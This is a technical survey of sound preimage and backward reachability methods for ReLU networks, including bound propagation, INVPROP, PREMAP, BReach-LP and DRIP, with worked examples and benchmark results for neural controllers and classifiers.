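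*Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) computes exact reachable sets for recurrent networks without unrolling them over time. These networks carry a hidden state from one step to the next and are often used to model dynamics. When exact computation takes too much time, the method replaces the graphs of some ReLUs with their convex hulls, which are triangles. It ranks the units that can switch within the domain by triangle area, which measures the accuracy lost in this replacement. The highest-ranked units keep their binary variables, up to a fixed limit, and the rest are relaxed. The sets are exact if the limit covers every unit that can switch. Otherwise they are outer approximations, and the user can adjust the limit to trade tightness for solving time.

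## Over-approximating a preimage with linear bounds

Exact methods slow down because every ReLU unit that can switch within the domain may double the number of cases. Enclosing each such unit between two straight lines avoids this case splitting. The whole network then lies between two linear functions of the state, and the preimage of a polyhedral target under a linear function is a single polyhedron. The result contains the exact preimage but may be larger, and computing it takes only a few matrix multiplications.

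### From one unit to the whole network

Let s be a hidden unit's pre-activation and z = ReLU(s) its output, and suppose that s stays between l and u over the domain. If l ≥ 0, the unit is always on and z = s. If u ≤ 0, it is always off and z = 0. If l < 0 < u, the unit is unstable, and two lines enclose it:

αs ≤ z ≤ u(s − l)/(u − l), for any α from 0 to 1

The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph, (l, 0) and (u, u), and no other straight line above the graph is lower at any point in between. The lower line passes through the origin, and its slope α is free. It matches the ReLU exactly where the unit is off if α = 0, and where the unit is on if α = 1.

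Now take an unsafe set U = {x' : Hx' ≤ h}, and let H_j and h_j be row j of H and entry j of h. The function

g_j(x) = h_j − H_j f(x)

is non-negative exactly when the next state satisfies constraint j. The following pass computes a linear upper bound on it:

1. Write g_j in terms of the last hidden layer's outputs, as a·z_{L−1} + e, where a = −W_Lᵀ H_jᵀ and e = h_j − H_j b_L.
2. Replace each output by one of its two lines. A unit with a positive coefficient gets its upper line and a unit with a negative coefficient gets its lower line, since both replacements can only raise the total. Units that are always on or always off keep their exact formula.
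3. The expression is now linear in the pre-activations s_{L−1}. Substitute s_{L−1} = W_{L−1} z_{L−2} + b_{L−1}, which makes it linear in the outputs of the layer before.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until only x remains.

The result is a linear function ḡ_j(x) that is at least g_j(x) everywhere in the domain. Swapping the two lines in step 2 gives a lower bound g̲_j(x) instead. This procedure is called backward bound propagation, and its best-known version is CROWN, which Huan Zhang and others introduced in 2018. It is "backward" because it passes the coefficients from the output layer to the input layer, all within a single time step. Forward reachability tools use the same pass to bound images.

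### Outer and inner sets

If x is in the domain and f(x) is in U, then g_j(x) ≥ 0 for every j. Since ḡ_j(x) ≥ g_j(x), it follows that ḡ_j(x) ≥ 0 for every j as well. The preimage therefore lies in the polyhedron

{x ∈ D : ḡ_j(x) ≥ 0 for all j}

which is an outer set. Lower bounds give an inner set by the same reasoning in the other direction. If g̲_j(x) ≥ 0 for all j, then every g_j(x) is non-negative too, and the model certainly sends x into U.

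The fold model shows how the outer set can fail. Its next state is x' = z₁ + z₂ − 1, with z₁ = ReLU(x) and z₂ = ReLU(−x), and both units are unstable over [−2, 2]. Their upper lines are (x + 2)/2 and (2 − x)/2. The target U = [0.5, 1] gives two constraints:

- For x' ≥ 0.5, g₁ = z₁ + z₂ − 1.5. The two upper lines add up to 2, so ḡ₁ = 0.5, which is never negative.
- For x' ≤ 1, g₂ = 2 − z₁ − z₂. With lower slopes α₁ and α₂, ḡ₂ = 2 − (α₁ − α₂)x, which is never negative on [−2, 2] either.

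Neither constraint excludes any state, so the outer set is the whole domain. This happens even though x' ≤ 1 is the tightest constant upper bound on the next state (interval arithmetic would give x' ≤ 3). Forward analysis needs only this maximum, but computing a preimage requires knowing which states bring x' close to it, and a constant bound doesn't show that. No other linear upper bound is tighter, because any line above |x| − 1 must be at least 1 at both ends of the domain and therefore everywhere between them.

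Splitting the domain at zero fixes this. Both units are stable on each half, so the bounds there are exact, and the union of the two resulting polyhedra is the exact preimage.

Without a cut, the inner approximation is better than the outer one. The lower bound on g₁ is (α₁ − α₂)x − 1.5, and the lower bound on g₂ is 0. Choosing α₁ = 1 and α₂ = 0 gives the inner set [1.5, 2], and swapping the slopes gives [−2, −1.5]. A union of inner sets is still an inner set, so these two passes recover the whole preimage. Outer sets combine by intersection, but here every outer set is the whole domain, so intersecting them doesn't help.

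### Bounds on the hidden units

Both lines depend on l and u, so the tightness of the outer set depends on how tightly l and u bound each hidden unit's range. Interval arithmetic takes the least computation to find these bounds. Starting the pass above at the hidden unit instead of the output gives tighter ones. The pass yields a linear function of x, which is easy to minimize or maximize over a box by setting each coordinate to the appropriate end of its range.

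The two-step fold, x'' = ||x| − 1| − 1, shows how much this matters. The units of its second hidden layer receive p and −p, where p = z₁ + z₂ − 1 is the state after one step. The linear bounds above give −1 ≤ p ≤ 1. The upper lines of the second layer are then (p + 1)/2 and (1 − p)/2, which add up to 1, so x'' ≤ 0. The upper bound on x'' − 0.5 is therefore −0.5 everywhere, so the outer set for the constraint x'' ≥ 0.5 is empty. This proves that no state in the domain reaches U in two steps. The exact method would have to check all four pieces to establish the same result.

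Interval arithmetic gives the looser range −1 ≤ p ≤ 3. The upper lines become 3(p + 1)/4 and (3 − p)/4. The same pass now gives x'' ≤ 1, and the outer set is again the whole domain.

Even the better of these two procedures is wasteful when the target covers a small part of the space, because it bounds each hidden unit over the whole domain, although only the states that lead to U matter.

### INVPROP: using the target to tighten the bounds

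Kotha, Brix and colleagues remedy this in *Provably Bounding Neural Network Preimages* with an algorithm called INVPROP. They describe the outer set by half-spaces whose directions the user chooses. For a direction c, the best half-space is c·x ≥ m, where m is the smallest value of c·x over the preimage. Finding m exactly is NP-complete, but any number below m also gives a valid half-space, only a looser one. The output constraint enters through a vector of multipliers γ, with one entry per constraint:

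min {c·x : x ∈ D, Hf(x) ≤ h} ≥ min {c·x + γ·(Hf(x) − h) : x ∈ D}, for every γ ≥ 0

The inequality holds because each entry of Hf(x) − h is zero or negative at any state in the preimage, so adding γ·(Hf(x) − h) cannot increase c·x. The right-hand side minimizes a function containing f over the domain, without an output constraint, and a pass from output to input can bound that minimum from below.

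The pass has a closed form. Fold H and h into the last layer, so that the network's output is Hf(x) − h, and write [v]₊ for max(v, 0) and [v]₋ for max(−v, 0). Then compute

ν_L = −γ,  ν̂_i = W_{i+1}ᵀ ν_{i+1}

and for each hidden unit set

- ν = ν̂ if the unit is always on
- ν = 0 if it is always off
- ν = u[ν̂]₊/(u − l) − α[ν̂]₋ if it is unstable

With l₀ and u₀ as the lower and upper corners of the domain, the bound on c·x is

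[c − W₁ᵀν₁]₊·l₀ − [c − W₁ᵀν₁]₋·u₀ − Σ ν_i·b_i + Σ u l [ν̂]₊/(u − l)

where the last sum runs over the unstable units. The first two terms pick the worst corner of the domain. The last sum is never positive, because l is negative, and it measures what the upper lines give away. Setting γ = 0 makes every ν zero and leaves only the domain's own limit in direction c. Any other non-negative γ, with any slopes between 0 and 1, also gives a valid bound. INVPROP can therefore improve γ and α by gradient ascent on a GPU and stop at any time, without a linear programming solver.

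The same formula also bounds the pre-activation of any hidden unit over the states that lead to the target, if a term for that unit is added. Kotha and colleagues show why this helps using the example f(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(x + 1) on [−2, 2] with the target [1, 1.02]. The first unit's pre-activation is x, which the domain alone limits to [−2, 2] and the target alone limits to at most 1.02. Under both constraints, its true range is [0, 0.01].

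A few rounds by hand come close to this range. Over [−2, 2] the upper lines of the two units are (x + 2)/2 and 3(x + 2)/4, which add up to 1.25(x + 2). For the constraint f(x) ≥ 1 and a multiplier γ, the lower bound on x is the minimum over the domain of

x + γ(1 − 1.25(x + 2))

With γ = 0.8 the terms in x cancel and the lower bound on x is −1.2. With γ = 0.4 it is −1.6, and with γ = 2 it is −6. All three are correct, but −6 is looser than the domain's limit of −2. For the upper bound, lower lines of slope 1 turn f(x) ≤ 1.02 into 2x + 1 ≤ 1.02, so x ≤ 0.01. The bounds −1.2 and 0.01 shrink the first unit's range from [−2, 2] to [−1.2, 0.01] and the second unit's from [−1, 3] to [−0.2, 1.01]. Drawing new upper lines over these ranges and repeating the calculation raises the lower bound to about −0.014, and a third round raises it to about −0.004.

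Ordinary bound propagation computes each layer's bounds once, from the input onward. INVPROP must iterate because each layer's bounds also depend on the layers after it. It starts from bounds that are quick to compute, updates the hidden layers from last to first, then updates the half-spaces, and repeats until the half-spaces stop improving. All the half-spaces share the same hidden bounds, so adding another half-space takes little extra time. Refining every layer this way takes time quadratic in the network's depth, compared with linear for ordinary propagation.

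The tightened ranges hold only for states that the model sends into this target, so they can't be reused for another target or for computing an image. They also don't give an inner set directly. To get one, an analyst can use INVPROP to over-approximate the set of states that violate each target constraint. Any state outside all of these sets satisfies every constraint.

### The control benchmark

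Kotha and colleagues tested INVPROP on a double integrator under a learned controller, with an obstacle at positions 4.5 to 5 and velocities −0.25 to 0.25. The dynamics are known and linear, and only the controller is learned, but they merged the two into one ReLU network with two inputs and layers of 12, 7 and 2 units. Chaining ten copies of this network gave the ten-step map. They bounded the obstacle's preimage under this map with 40 half-planes at evenly spaced angles. They measured tightness as the volume of the outer set divided by the volume of the true preimage, where 1 is perfect, and estimated both volumes from a million samples.

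The baseline was ReBreach-LP, a linear programming method by Rober and colleagues. Ten steps back, its ratio was 4,021 and it took 42.9 seconds, even with the input region split. INVPROP reached 1.46 in 17.9 seconds without splitting. The paper reports these gains as factors of 2,500 in tightness and 2.5 in speed, though the exact quotients are about 2,750 and 2.4. Much of the gain comes from repeated tightening, which shrank the hidden-unit ranges by about two orders of magnitude and the volume of the outer set by about four orders of magnitude.

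The factor of 2,500 is due as much to the weakness of the baseline, ReBreach-LP, as to INVPROP. ReBreach-LP's bounds loosened with every further step back, so they were loosest at ten steps. A later method by Everett and others was numerically unstable at ten steps, and Kotha and colleagues left it out of the comparison, although preliminary tests favoured INVPROP over that method too.

The second control test was a quadrotor with six state variables, three positions and three velocities, again with linear dynamics and a learned controller. The merged network had layers of 26, 26, 9, 9 and 3 units. INVPROP bounded the three positions with a box of volume 0.0000249 in 214 seconds. ReBreach-LP took 662 seconds and 15,625 partitions to reach a volume of 0.064. By these figures, INVPROP's box was about 2,570 times smaller and its run 3.1 times faster. The paper's text gives 257 and 3.29, probably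 by mistake.

INVPROP's half-spaces always enclose a convex region, so tightening them can't make that region smaller than the convex hull of the preimage. For the fold model, that hull is the whole domain. Kotha and colleagues ran into the same limit on a small classifier with two inputs, 400 units in its first two layers and a non-convex preimage. An exact solver took 1,562 seconds to find the best 40 half-planes and still ended at a ratio of 1.47, while INVPROP took 3.8 seconds and ended at 4.39. When they split the input square into four quadrants and bounded each separately, INVPROP reached 1.14 in 12 seconds, better than the exact solver could do with one convex set.

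### PREMAP: where to cut

Cutting the domain helps only if the cuts fall in useful places and the number of cells stays manageable. Halving a box along each of its d coordinates already produces 2^d cells. Zhang, Wang and Kwiatkowska addressed how to choose the cuts for inner sets in *Provable Preimage Under-Approximation for Neural Networks (Full Version)* (2023). Zhang, Wang and colleagues extended the method to outer sets in *PREMAP* (2024), which appeared in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* in 2025.

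PREMAP keeps a list of cells that cover the domain. For each cell it computes the polyhedron of the ḡ_j, using bounds that need to hold only in that cell. It then splits the cell where the outer set exceeds the true preimage by the largest volume, computes bounds for the two new cells, and repeats. The union of the cells' polyhedra is a valid outer set after every round, so the user can stop whenever it is tight enough.

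Suppose the first cut of the fold model's domain falls at 1 instead of 0. The cell [1, 2] gives exactly its part of the preimage, [1.5, 2]. On [−2, 1], the upper lines add up to (4 − x)/3, which is at least 1.5 only when x ≤ −0.5, so this cell contributes [−2, −0.5]. The union is twice as long as the true preimage. All of the excess is in [−2, 1], so PREMAP would cut that cell next. Halving it at −0.5 gives [−2, −1.5] on the left and nothing on the right, which makes the union exact.

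Computing a polyhedron's exact volume is slow, so PREMAP samples points in the cell and measures the share that fall inside the outer polyhedron and the share that the network maps into the target. It uses the samples only to guide its search. A poor sample can lead to a wasteful cut, but the union still contains the whole preimage because the linear bounds hold at every state.

The samples also guide the choice of the slopes α. A verifier that wants to prove a property of all states tunes α for the single worst state. PREMAP instead minimises an estimate of the volume of the outer polyhedron in a cell C:

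(vol(C)/N) Σ_k σ(−log Σ_j exp(−ḡ_j(x_k)))

Here x₁ to x_N are the sampled points and σ is the sigmoid. A point lies in the polyhedron when the smallest ḡ_j at that point is non-negative. The log-sum-exp expression smoothly approximates that minimum, and the sigmoid replaces the yes-or-no test with a value that rises smoothly from 0 to 1. For inner sets, PREMAP maximises the same expression with g̲_j in place of ḡ_j.

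The fold model's inner set, {x : (α₁ − α₂)x ≥ 1.5}, shows why the smoothing is needed. With slopes of 0.75 and 0.25, this set is empty on [−2, 2], and it stays empty when either slope changes a little. The true volume is therefore zero near these slopes, and so is its gradient. The smooth score rises as α₁ − α₂ grows, because points near x = 2 come closer to satisfying the constraint, and this leads the optimiser toward [1.5, 2].

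PREMAP offers two kinds of cut, and the user picks one for the whole run. An input cut halves a cell along one coordinate. PREMAP tries every coordinate and keeps the one with the best smooth score. Across the three larger controllers tested, this rule needed about half as many polyhedra for outer sets as an earlier rule that compared plain volumes.

A ReLU cut divides a cell by the sign of one unstable unit's pre-activation, which makes that unit exactly linear on each side. PREMAP chooses the unit that divides the samples most evenly. Once every unstable unit has been cut, each remaining cell has a single activation pattern and the computed preimage is exact. Repeated ReLU cuts therefore refine a single polyhedron, which takes little compute to find, into the full enumeration of pieces.

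In the first hidden layer, the pre-activation s is linear in x, so the boundary of a ReLU cut is a hyperplane. In later layers the boundary bends, and the analyst has only linear bounds s̲(x) ≤ s ≤ s̄(x). A sound outer set must then use s̄(x) ≥ 0 for the side where the unit is on and s̲(x) ≤ 0 for the side where it is off. The two pieces may overlap, but the cut excludes no states.

### Results on controllers and classifiers

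Zhang and colleagues first compared PREMAP with exact computation on very small networks. On a parking classifier with two inputs and 20 hidden units, the exact method took about 3,200 seconds. PREMAP computed an outer set in 1.1 seconds, with a ratio of 1.08, and INVPROP took 0.8 seconds, with a ratio of 1.06. On nine aircraft-advisory networks, each with 21 hidden units and four inputs (one held fixed), the exact method took 6,363 seconds on average and produced 131 polyhedra. PREMAP typically needed one polyhedron and about one second, with a ratio of 1.04.

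Three larger controllers were too big for the exact method. The researchers asked for an outer set with a ratio of at most 1.25, and ran a newer version of INVPROP that also divides the input region:

| Controller | Inputs | Hidden units | INVPROP: ratio, time | PREMAP: ratio, time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole (balance a pole) | 4 | 128 | 1.12, 225 s | 1.24, 5.8 s |
| Lunarlander (land a craft) | 8 | 128 | 1.38, 358 s | 1.25, 50 s |
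| Dubinsrejoin (fly in formation) | 8 | 512 | 1.88, 361 s | 1.23, 8.8 s |

On these networks, choosing the cuts well helped more than using the target to tighten the hidden bounds. INVPROP's result for the cartpole is tighter than PREMAP's, but INVPROP used 196 polyhedra and PREMAP used 8. Zhang and colleagues suggest combining the two methods, since PREMAP could use INVPROP's bounds within each cell.

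Input cuts also needed fewer polyhedra than ReLU cuts on these controllers. In tests on inner sets over smaller domains, they needed 3, 36 and 2 for the three networks, compared with 106, 134 and 226 for ReLU cuts. One cut through the input box can fix the sign of many units at once, while a ReLU cut is certain to fix only one. However, input cuts were slower on the lunar lander, taking 35 seconds compared with 14, because PREMAP tries all eight coordinates before each cut. Neural dynamics models also usually have few inputs (the state variables and controls), so input cuts are the natural first choice.

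ReLU cuts matter for images. PREMAP bounded the preimages of a digit classifier with 784 inputs and six layers of 100 units, where only the pixels in a patch could vary. For a 10 × 10 patch in the centre, it reached a ratio of 1.10 in about 260 seconds with 387 polyhedra. Low ratios are easier to reach here because most changes to a patch don't alter the classification, so the preimage fills most of the region. For this patch, the uncut region already met Zhang and colleagues' usual target of 1.25, and they had to set a stricter one. An unsafe set is usually small compared with the domain, which makes its preimage a harder test.

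*Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification* (Björklund, Zaitsev and colleagues, 2025) introduces PREMAP2, the successor to PREMAP. PREMAP2 uses ReLU cuts and chooses units mainly by how much error their relaxation adds to the output bound, instead of by how evenly they divide the samples. After each cut it also works out what the cut implies for units in earlier layers, and it draws new samples when a cell has too few. Removing the improvements one at a time showed that the new choice of units helped most. Shortcuts that skip unnecessary optimisation also helped a lot, while the tighter bounds on earlier layers made little difference.

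For outer sets of the three controllers, PREMAP2 took 3.1, 1.6 and 2.1 seconds, compared with 11.5, 8.4 and 221 seconds for the original. Björklund and colleagues measured the roughly 100-fold speedup on the third controller, for formation flying, by running both programs with ReLU cuts. The original had taken only 18.7 seconds on the same problem with input cuts, though on different hardware. Inner sets are still harder to compute. After ten minutes on the formation-flying controller, PREMAP2 had covered 47% of the preimage, short of its 75% target, and the original had covered none.

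The largest networks in the study classify traffic signs from images with 3,072 inputs. One has three fully connected layers of 300 units, and the other is convolutional, with 28,800 activations in its first layer. In each problem, a patch of 3 × 3 to 6 × 6 pixels varied, or 27 to 108 inputs. Among the outer-set problems that needed at least one cut, PREMAP2 finished 61% within ten minutes on the first network and 50% on the second, compared with 4% and 0% for the original PREMAP.

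All of these networks are controllers or classifiers, and none predicts a next state. The number of output constraints is likely to matter for neural dynamics models. The cartpole target has one constraint, and the targets for the other two controllers have three and six, but an unsafe box in a state space with n variables has 2n, or 16 for eight variables. Each constraint adds a pass through the network, and Zhang and colleagues found that the number of cuts grows with both the number of constraints and the size of the network. An analyst can leave out some constraints and still get an outer set, but a larger one.

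### Guarantees that hold only with high probability

Sampling can also replace the linear bounds. *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* (2025) introduces RF-ProVe, which learns a description of the preimage from sampled inputs, much like a random forest, which combines many decision trees trained on random subsets of the data. It then draws more samples where they are most useful. RF-ProVe is designed to describe the preimage with few regions and to handle problems where both exact and bound-based methods run out of time.

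RF-ProVe's guarantees are statistical. With high confidence, few of the inputs in its regions lie outside the preimage (high purity), and the regions miss little of the preimage (high coverage). PREMAP also uses samples, but only to guide its choice of cuts and slopes, and its outer set is certain to contain the preimage.

An avoid proof needs that certainty, because even a set that covers 99% of the preimage leaves out states that the model sends into U. Trajectories may also reach those missing states more than 1% of the time, since coverage measures volume under the sampling distribution and a controlled system may return repeatedly to the same small region. A learned description of this kind can be used to estimate the preimage's size and location or to suggest where to place cuts, but the proof needs a set with guaranteed bounds to exclude states.

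## Choosing and shrinking the region over which the network is bounded

Linear bounds on a network loosen as the region they cover grows. To compute a preimage with them, an analyst needs a region that contains the whole preimage and little else. That region is hard to choose because the preimage is not yet known. The whole domain is always a valid choice, but Kotha and colleagues call the resulting bounds "almost vacuous" in *Provably Bounding Neural Network Preimages*.

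A model with a single ReLU shows the problem:

x' = 0.5x + ReLU(x), on D = [−2, 2], with U = [2, 3]

The model multiplies positive states by 1.5 and negative states by 0.5, so the preimage of U is [4/3, 2]. Over D the ReLU's input can have either sign, so linear bounds only narrow the preimage to [1, 2]. Over [4/3, 2] the ReLU is always active and the bounds are exact, but choosing that interval requires already knowing the preimage.

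There are two ways to break this circular dependency. One uses known physics to find a smaller region before bounding the network. The other starts with the whole domain and shrinks it over several passes.

### Using control limits to find a region

Rober, Everett and How (2022), in *Backward Reachability Analysis for Neural Feedback Loops*, rely on known physics. Their network is a controller, u = π(x), and the system it controls is linear, x' = Ax + Bu + c. They also assume control limits, meaning a known range that u never leaves, such as a motor's maximum thrust. Their algorithm, BReach-LP, goes one step back in three stages:

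1. Ignore the network and let u take any value within the control limits. For each state variable, solve two linear programs, which find its smallest and largest values among the states that some allowed u sends into U. The results form a box R.
2. Compute a linear relaxation of the controller over R, which gives two linear functions with π_L(x) ≤ π(x) ≤ π_U(x).
3. Solve two more linear programs per state variable, this time allowing only values of u between π_L(x) and π_U(x). The results form a smaller box, which is the outer set.

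Both boxes contain the preimage. If the controller sends x into U, then u = π(x) is an allowed control that takes x into U, so x lies in R. The linear bounds hold everywhere in R, so the same u also meets the tighter condition in stage 3.

Suppose that in the one-ReLU model 0.5x is the known physics and ReLU(x) is the controller, whose output u must lie between 0 and 2. Then 0.5x + u can reach 2 only if x ≥ 0, so R = [0, 2]. The ReLU is always on in that interval, and stage 3 returns [4/3, 2], the exact preimage. If the analyst knows only that u lies between −5 and 5, stage 1 requires only x ≥ −6, which excludes nothing in D, and stage 3 returns [1, 2]. The method therefore helps only when the control limits are tight enough to exclude part of D.

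### Guided partitioning

Even with good limits, R can be much larger than the preimage, because it contains every state that some allowed control could send into U. Rober, Everett and How divide R into a uniform grid, relax the controller separately in each cell, and combine the results. The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of state variables.

In a longer follow-up paper, Rober and colleagues replace the grid with guided partitioning. The algorithm draws random states from R, simulates one step from each, and finds the smallest box Q containing the sampled states that reach U. The final answer is a box containing the preimage, so it must contain Q however finely R is divided, and cuts inside Q can't shrink it. The algorithm therefore repeatedly cuts the piece farthest from Q. Each cut leaves all the piece's samples that reach U on one side, or halves the piece if it has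 none. A piece needs no further cuts if none of its states can satisfy the relaxed constraints. Cutting ends when the pieces become too small or reach a set number. As in PREMAP, the samples only guide the cuts, so a bad sample can't make the result unsound.

Rober and colleagues tested this on a quadrotor with six state variables, linear dynamics and a controller with 40 hidden units. The coarsest uniform grid that proved the quadrotor would avoid an obstacle had five intervals per variable, or 15,625 cells. With 12 linear programs per cell, that is 187,500 programs for each step back. They measured the effect of three changes, adding one at a time:

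| Configuration | Time |
|---|---|
| Uniform grid | 3,796 s |
| Also reuse the set-up work from one linear program to the next | 2,064 s |
| Also skip programs that cannot enlarge the box found so far | 1,365 s |
| Also replace the grid with guided partitioning | 28 s |

The total speedup is about 136-fold, of which guided partitioning accounts for a factor of about 49. The last run had a budget of 750 pieces. These figures also help interpret the quadrotor comparison in the INVPROP paper, because its baseline used as many partitions as the uniform grid and no guided partitioning. However, the 28 seconds come from a different machine and from a run that only had to prove safety, not find the tightest box.

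When the analysis goes back several steps, cutting R into finer pieces eventually stops helping. To find the states two steps before U, HyBReach-LP, the algorithm in the follow-up paper, solves linear programs that trace each state through the outer set one step before U and then into U, using bounds on the controller at both steps. Cutting R tightens the bounds at the earlier step. At the later step, the programs use a single pair of linear functions that holds over the whole outer set, and these stay loose however finely R is cut.

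*A Hybrid Partitioning Strategy for Backward Reachability of Neural Feedback Loops* (Rober, Everett and colleagues, 2022) gets past this limit by also dividing the target. Each part of the target has its own, smaller outer set at every step, so the bounds that later programs reuse are tighter. The test system was a double integrator with a controller of ten hidden units. Going five steps back, 144 pieces of R and an undivided target left an error that cutting R further could not reduce. With 16 target parts and 9 pieces of R for each, the error came close to zero with the same number of linear programs, since both configurations have 144 combinations. Dividing only the target gave the worst results, because R can be large even for a tiny target.

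### Why control limits fail for a neural dynamics model

Stage 1 of BReach-LP works because the equation x' = Ax + Bu + c still relates the current state to the next one when the network is ignored. In a neural dynamics model x' = f(x, u), the network is the only link between the two. Without it, any state in D might go to U, so R is the whole domain. Control limits don't shrink R, because D already includes them. Rober, Everett and How treat backward analysis of a learned dynamics model as a separate problem that their method isn't meant to solve.

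A learned residual is an intermediate case. If the analyst ignores the network, the known physics p remains, and forward bounds on the network's output over D can replace the control limits. Suppose 0.5x is the physics in the one-ReLU model and ReLU(x) is the learned correction. The correction lies between 0 and 2 over D, so the calculation above again gives R = [0, 2] and then the exact preimage.

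The same trick fails for the fold model in its residual form, x' = x − 1 + r(x) with r(x) = 2 ReLU(−x). Over [−2, 2], r lies between 0 and 4. For any x between −2.5 and 2, some r in that range gives x' in U = [0.5, 1], so the trick removes none of [−2, 2]. Here the correction is as large as the motion it corrects. The trick should work better when the physics accounts for most of the motion and the network adds a small amount, which is the usual reason to learn a residual.

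### Turning each outer set into the next domain

Domain refinement works without any known physics. It starts from the fact that an outer set is itself a region that contains the preimage. An analyst can therefore compute a loose outer set over the whole domain, bound the network again over that smaller set, and repeat. As before, let g_j(x) = h_j − H_j f(x), which is non-negative exactly when the next state satisfies the j-th constraint of U. The loop is:

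1. Set D₀ = D.
2. Over D_k, compute linear upper bounds ḡ_j on every g_j, including fresh bounds on the hidden units.
3. Set D_{k+1} = {x ∈ D_k : ḡ_j(x) ≥ 0 for all j}.
4. Stop if the region has barely shrunk or the passes have run out. Otherwise return to step 2.

For the one-ReLU model, the first pass uses the ReLU's upper line over [−2, 2], which is (x + 2)/2. The next state is then at most 0.5x + (x + 2)/2 = x + 1. To reach 2, a state must satisfy x ≥ 1, so D₁ = [1, 2]. Over D₁ the ReLU is always on and the next state is exactly 1.5x. The second pass therefore gives x ≥ 4/3, and D₂ = [4/3, 2] is the exact preimage, so a third pass doesn't change it.

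INVPROP finds the same first bound by another route. With multiplier γ, its lower bound on x is the minimum over [−2, 2] of

x + γ(2 − (x + 1)) = x + γ(1 − x)

With γ = 1 the terms in x cancel and the bound is 1. Other multipliers give weaker bounds, such as −0.5 for γ = 0.5 and 0 for γ = 2. In this model the hidden unit's input is x itself, so tightening the unit's range and shrinking the domain are the same operation. In deeper networks they differ, because INVPROP applies the target to every hidden layer directly, while domain refinement uses the target only to shrink the input region.

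The loop is sound because every D_k contains P, the preimage of U in D, as we can show by induction. D₀ contains P because D₀ = D. If D_k contains P, then any state x in P lies in D_k, where the bounds hold, so ḡ_j(x) ≥ g_j(x) for every j. The model sends x into U, so g_j(x) ≥ 0 for every j. Therefore ḡ_j(x) ≥ 0 for every j, and x lies in D_{k+1}.

The user can therefore stop after any pass and still have a valid outer set. The user can also replace D_{k+1} with a simpler shape that contains it, such as a box, without losing soundness. If some D_k is empty, no state in the domain reaches U in one step.

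The bounds from a later pass can be wrong outside the region that pass used. In the second pass above, the upper bound 1.5x equals −1.5 at x = −1, but the model maps −1 to −0.5. This error is harmless because the first pass had already proved that −1 is not in the preimage.

Some problems need a stopping rule because the loop gets closer to the answer without ever reaching it. In the earlier INVPROP example, f(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(x + 1) with target [1, 1.02], the lower end of the preimage is 0. The third pass brings the computed lower end to about −0.004, and each later pass roughly halves the remaining gap. The kink at zero stays inside the region, so ReLU(x) never becomes linear over it. If the loop stops when the previous region is less than 1% larger than the new one, it ends after eight passes, with a lower end of about −0.0001.

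### When refinement cannot start

For the fold model, x' = |x| − 1 with U = [0.5, 1], refinement does not shrink the region. The preimage has a piece at each end of the domain, and each pass returns a convex region, so the first pass returns the whole domain. The second pass then bounds the network over the same region and gets the same result. Only cutting the domain into parts can help.

Refinement makes the exact position of a cut much less important. With a cut at 1.4, far from the kink at zero, the network is linear on [1.4, 2] and a single pass gives [1.5, 2]. On [−2, 1.4], the first pass reduces the upper end to 0.83 and the second to −0.79. Both ReLU inputs then have a fixed sign, and the third pass gives [−2, −1.5]. The two resulting intervals are the exact preimage. The same happens for any cut strictly between −1.5 and 1.5. A cut outside that range fails because it leaves parts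 of both pieces of the preimage on the same side.

Cutting is useful for separating the pieces of a preimage, and refinement for trimming the empty space around each piece. A method such as PREMAP, which uses cuts for both purposes, would need a second cut on [−2, 1.4].

Refinement can also stall when the region could still shrink without losing any of the preimage. The two-step fold has an empty preimage, but a first pass with interval arithmetic on the hidden units returns the whole domain, and so does every later pass. A tighter relaxation helps here.

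### DRIP

Rober, Everett and How had already taken a step toward refinement with their second algorithm, ReBReach-LP. It runs BReach-LP over all time steps, relaxes the controller again over the resulting outer sets, and then solves new linear programs that trace each state forward to the target. On the double integrator, this reduced the error at the last step from 21.96 to 2.74, where the error is the excess area divided by the area of the tightest box around the true preimage. The runtime rose from 1.3 to 3.4 seconds.

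Everett, Bunel and Omidshafiei (2022), in *DRIP*, turned this single repeat into a loop, for linear systems with a learned controller. DRIP, short for Domain Refinement Iteration with Polytopes, also changes how the computation represents sets:

- Earlier versions bounded the controller π and then solved linear programs. DRIP bounds the whole closed loop, x' = Ax + Bπ(x) + c, using the rows of H as the directions to bound. Each pass therefore gives half-spaces directly, without a linear program for each side of a box.
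- DRIP can relax the network over a polyhedron instead of the box around it. If the columns of V are the polyhedron's vertices, every state in it is Vs for some vector s of non-negative weights that add up to 1. Multiplication by V becomes an extra linear layer at the front of the network, and the minimum of a linear function over the polyhedron is its smallest value at a vertex.

DRIP treats the closed loop as a single function, which a neural dynamics model could replace. The initial region would need to change, because DRIP, like BReach-LP, computes it from control limits. Akinwande and colleagues describe DRIP as removing the need for such limits, which is true of its central lemma but not of the published algorithm. The lemma accepts any outer set as a starting point, including the whole domain.

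On the double integrator, Everett and colleagues report an error 371 times smaller than BReach-LP's in a similar running time, about 0.3 seconds, without dividing any set. They also tested the method's components separately. With boxes alone, the loop stopped improving after five passes. Using the target's directions made the first three backward steps nearly exact, and relaxing over polyhedra tightened the last two.

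Their other experiment used a ground robot on a plane, with a controller of 20 hidden units trained to steer around an obstacle. They divided the obstacle into four cells, a quarter of the number in earlier work, and ran 15 passes. The resulting one-step outer set lay entirely inside the obstacle, so any state that can enter the obstacle in one step is already in it. A robot that starts outside therefore never enters, and computing one step back was enough to prove safety for all time.

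Polyhedra take more computation as the analysis goes further back. Every pass adds one half-space for each constraint of the target, and the outer set then becomes the target for the next step back. With two state variables, a box as the target and five passes per step, the count can reach 24 half-spaces after one step, 124 after two and 624 after three. Finding the vertices is worse in high dimensions, because their number can grow exponentially with the number of state variables. The variant DRIP-HPoly relaxes over the polyhedron's bounding box, so it needs no vertices. Solving linear programs to put a box around the set after each step would stop the growth in half-spaces. Everett and colleagues found that unnecessary, but both of their systems have only two state variables. Kotha and colleagues found DRIP's implementation unstable at ten steps.

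### DRiPy and curved physics

Linear physics lets DRIP pass its bounds straight through the closed loop. DRiPy, the version by Akinwande and colleagues, handles curved physics. It is the backward half of their FaBRIC strategy, which also analyses the system forward. The next state is again x + (F(x) + u(x) + ε)δ, with known physics F and a ReLU controller u. Each pass does the following:

1. Enclose every curved function in F between piecewise-linear bounds over the current region.
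2. Write the controller, the enclosures and the condition that the next state lies in U as mixed-integer linear constraints.
3. For each state variable, solve one program for its smallest value and one for its largest. The resulting box is the new region.
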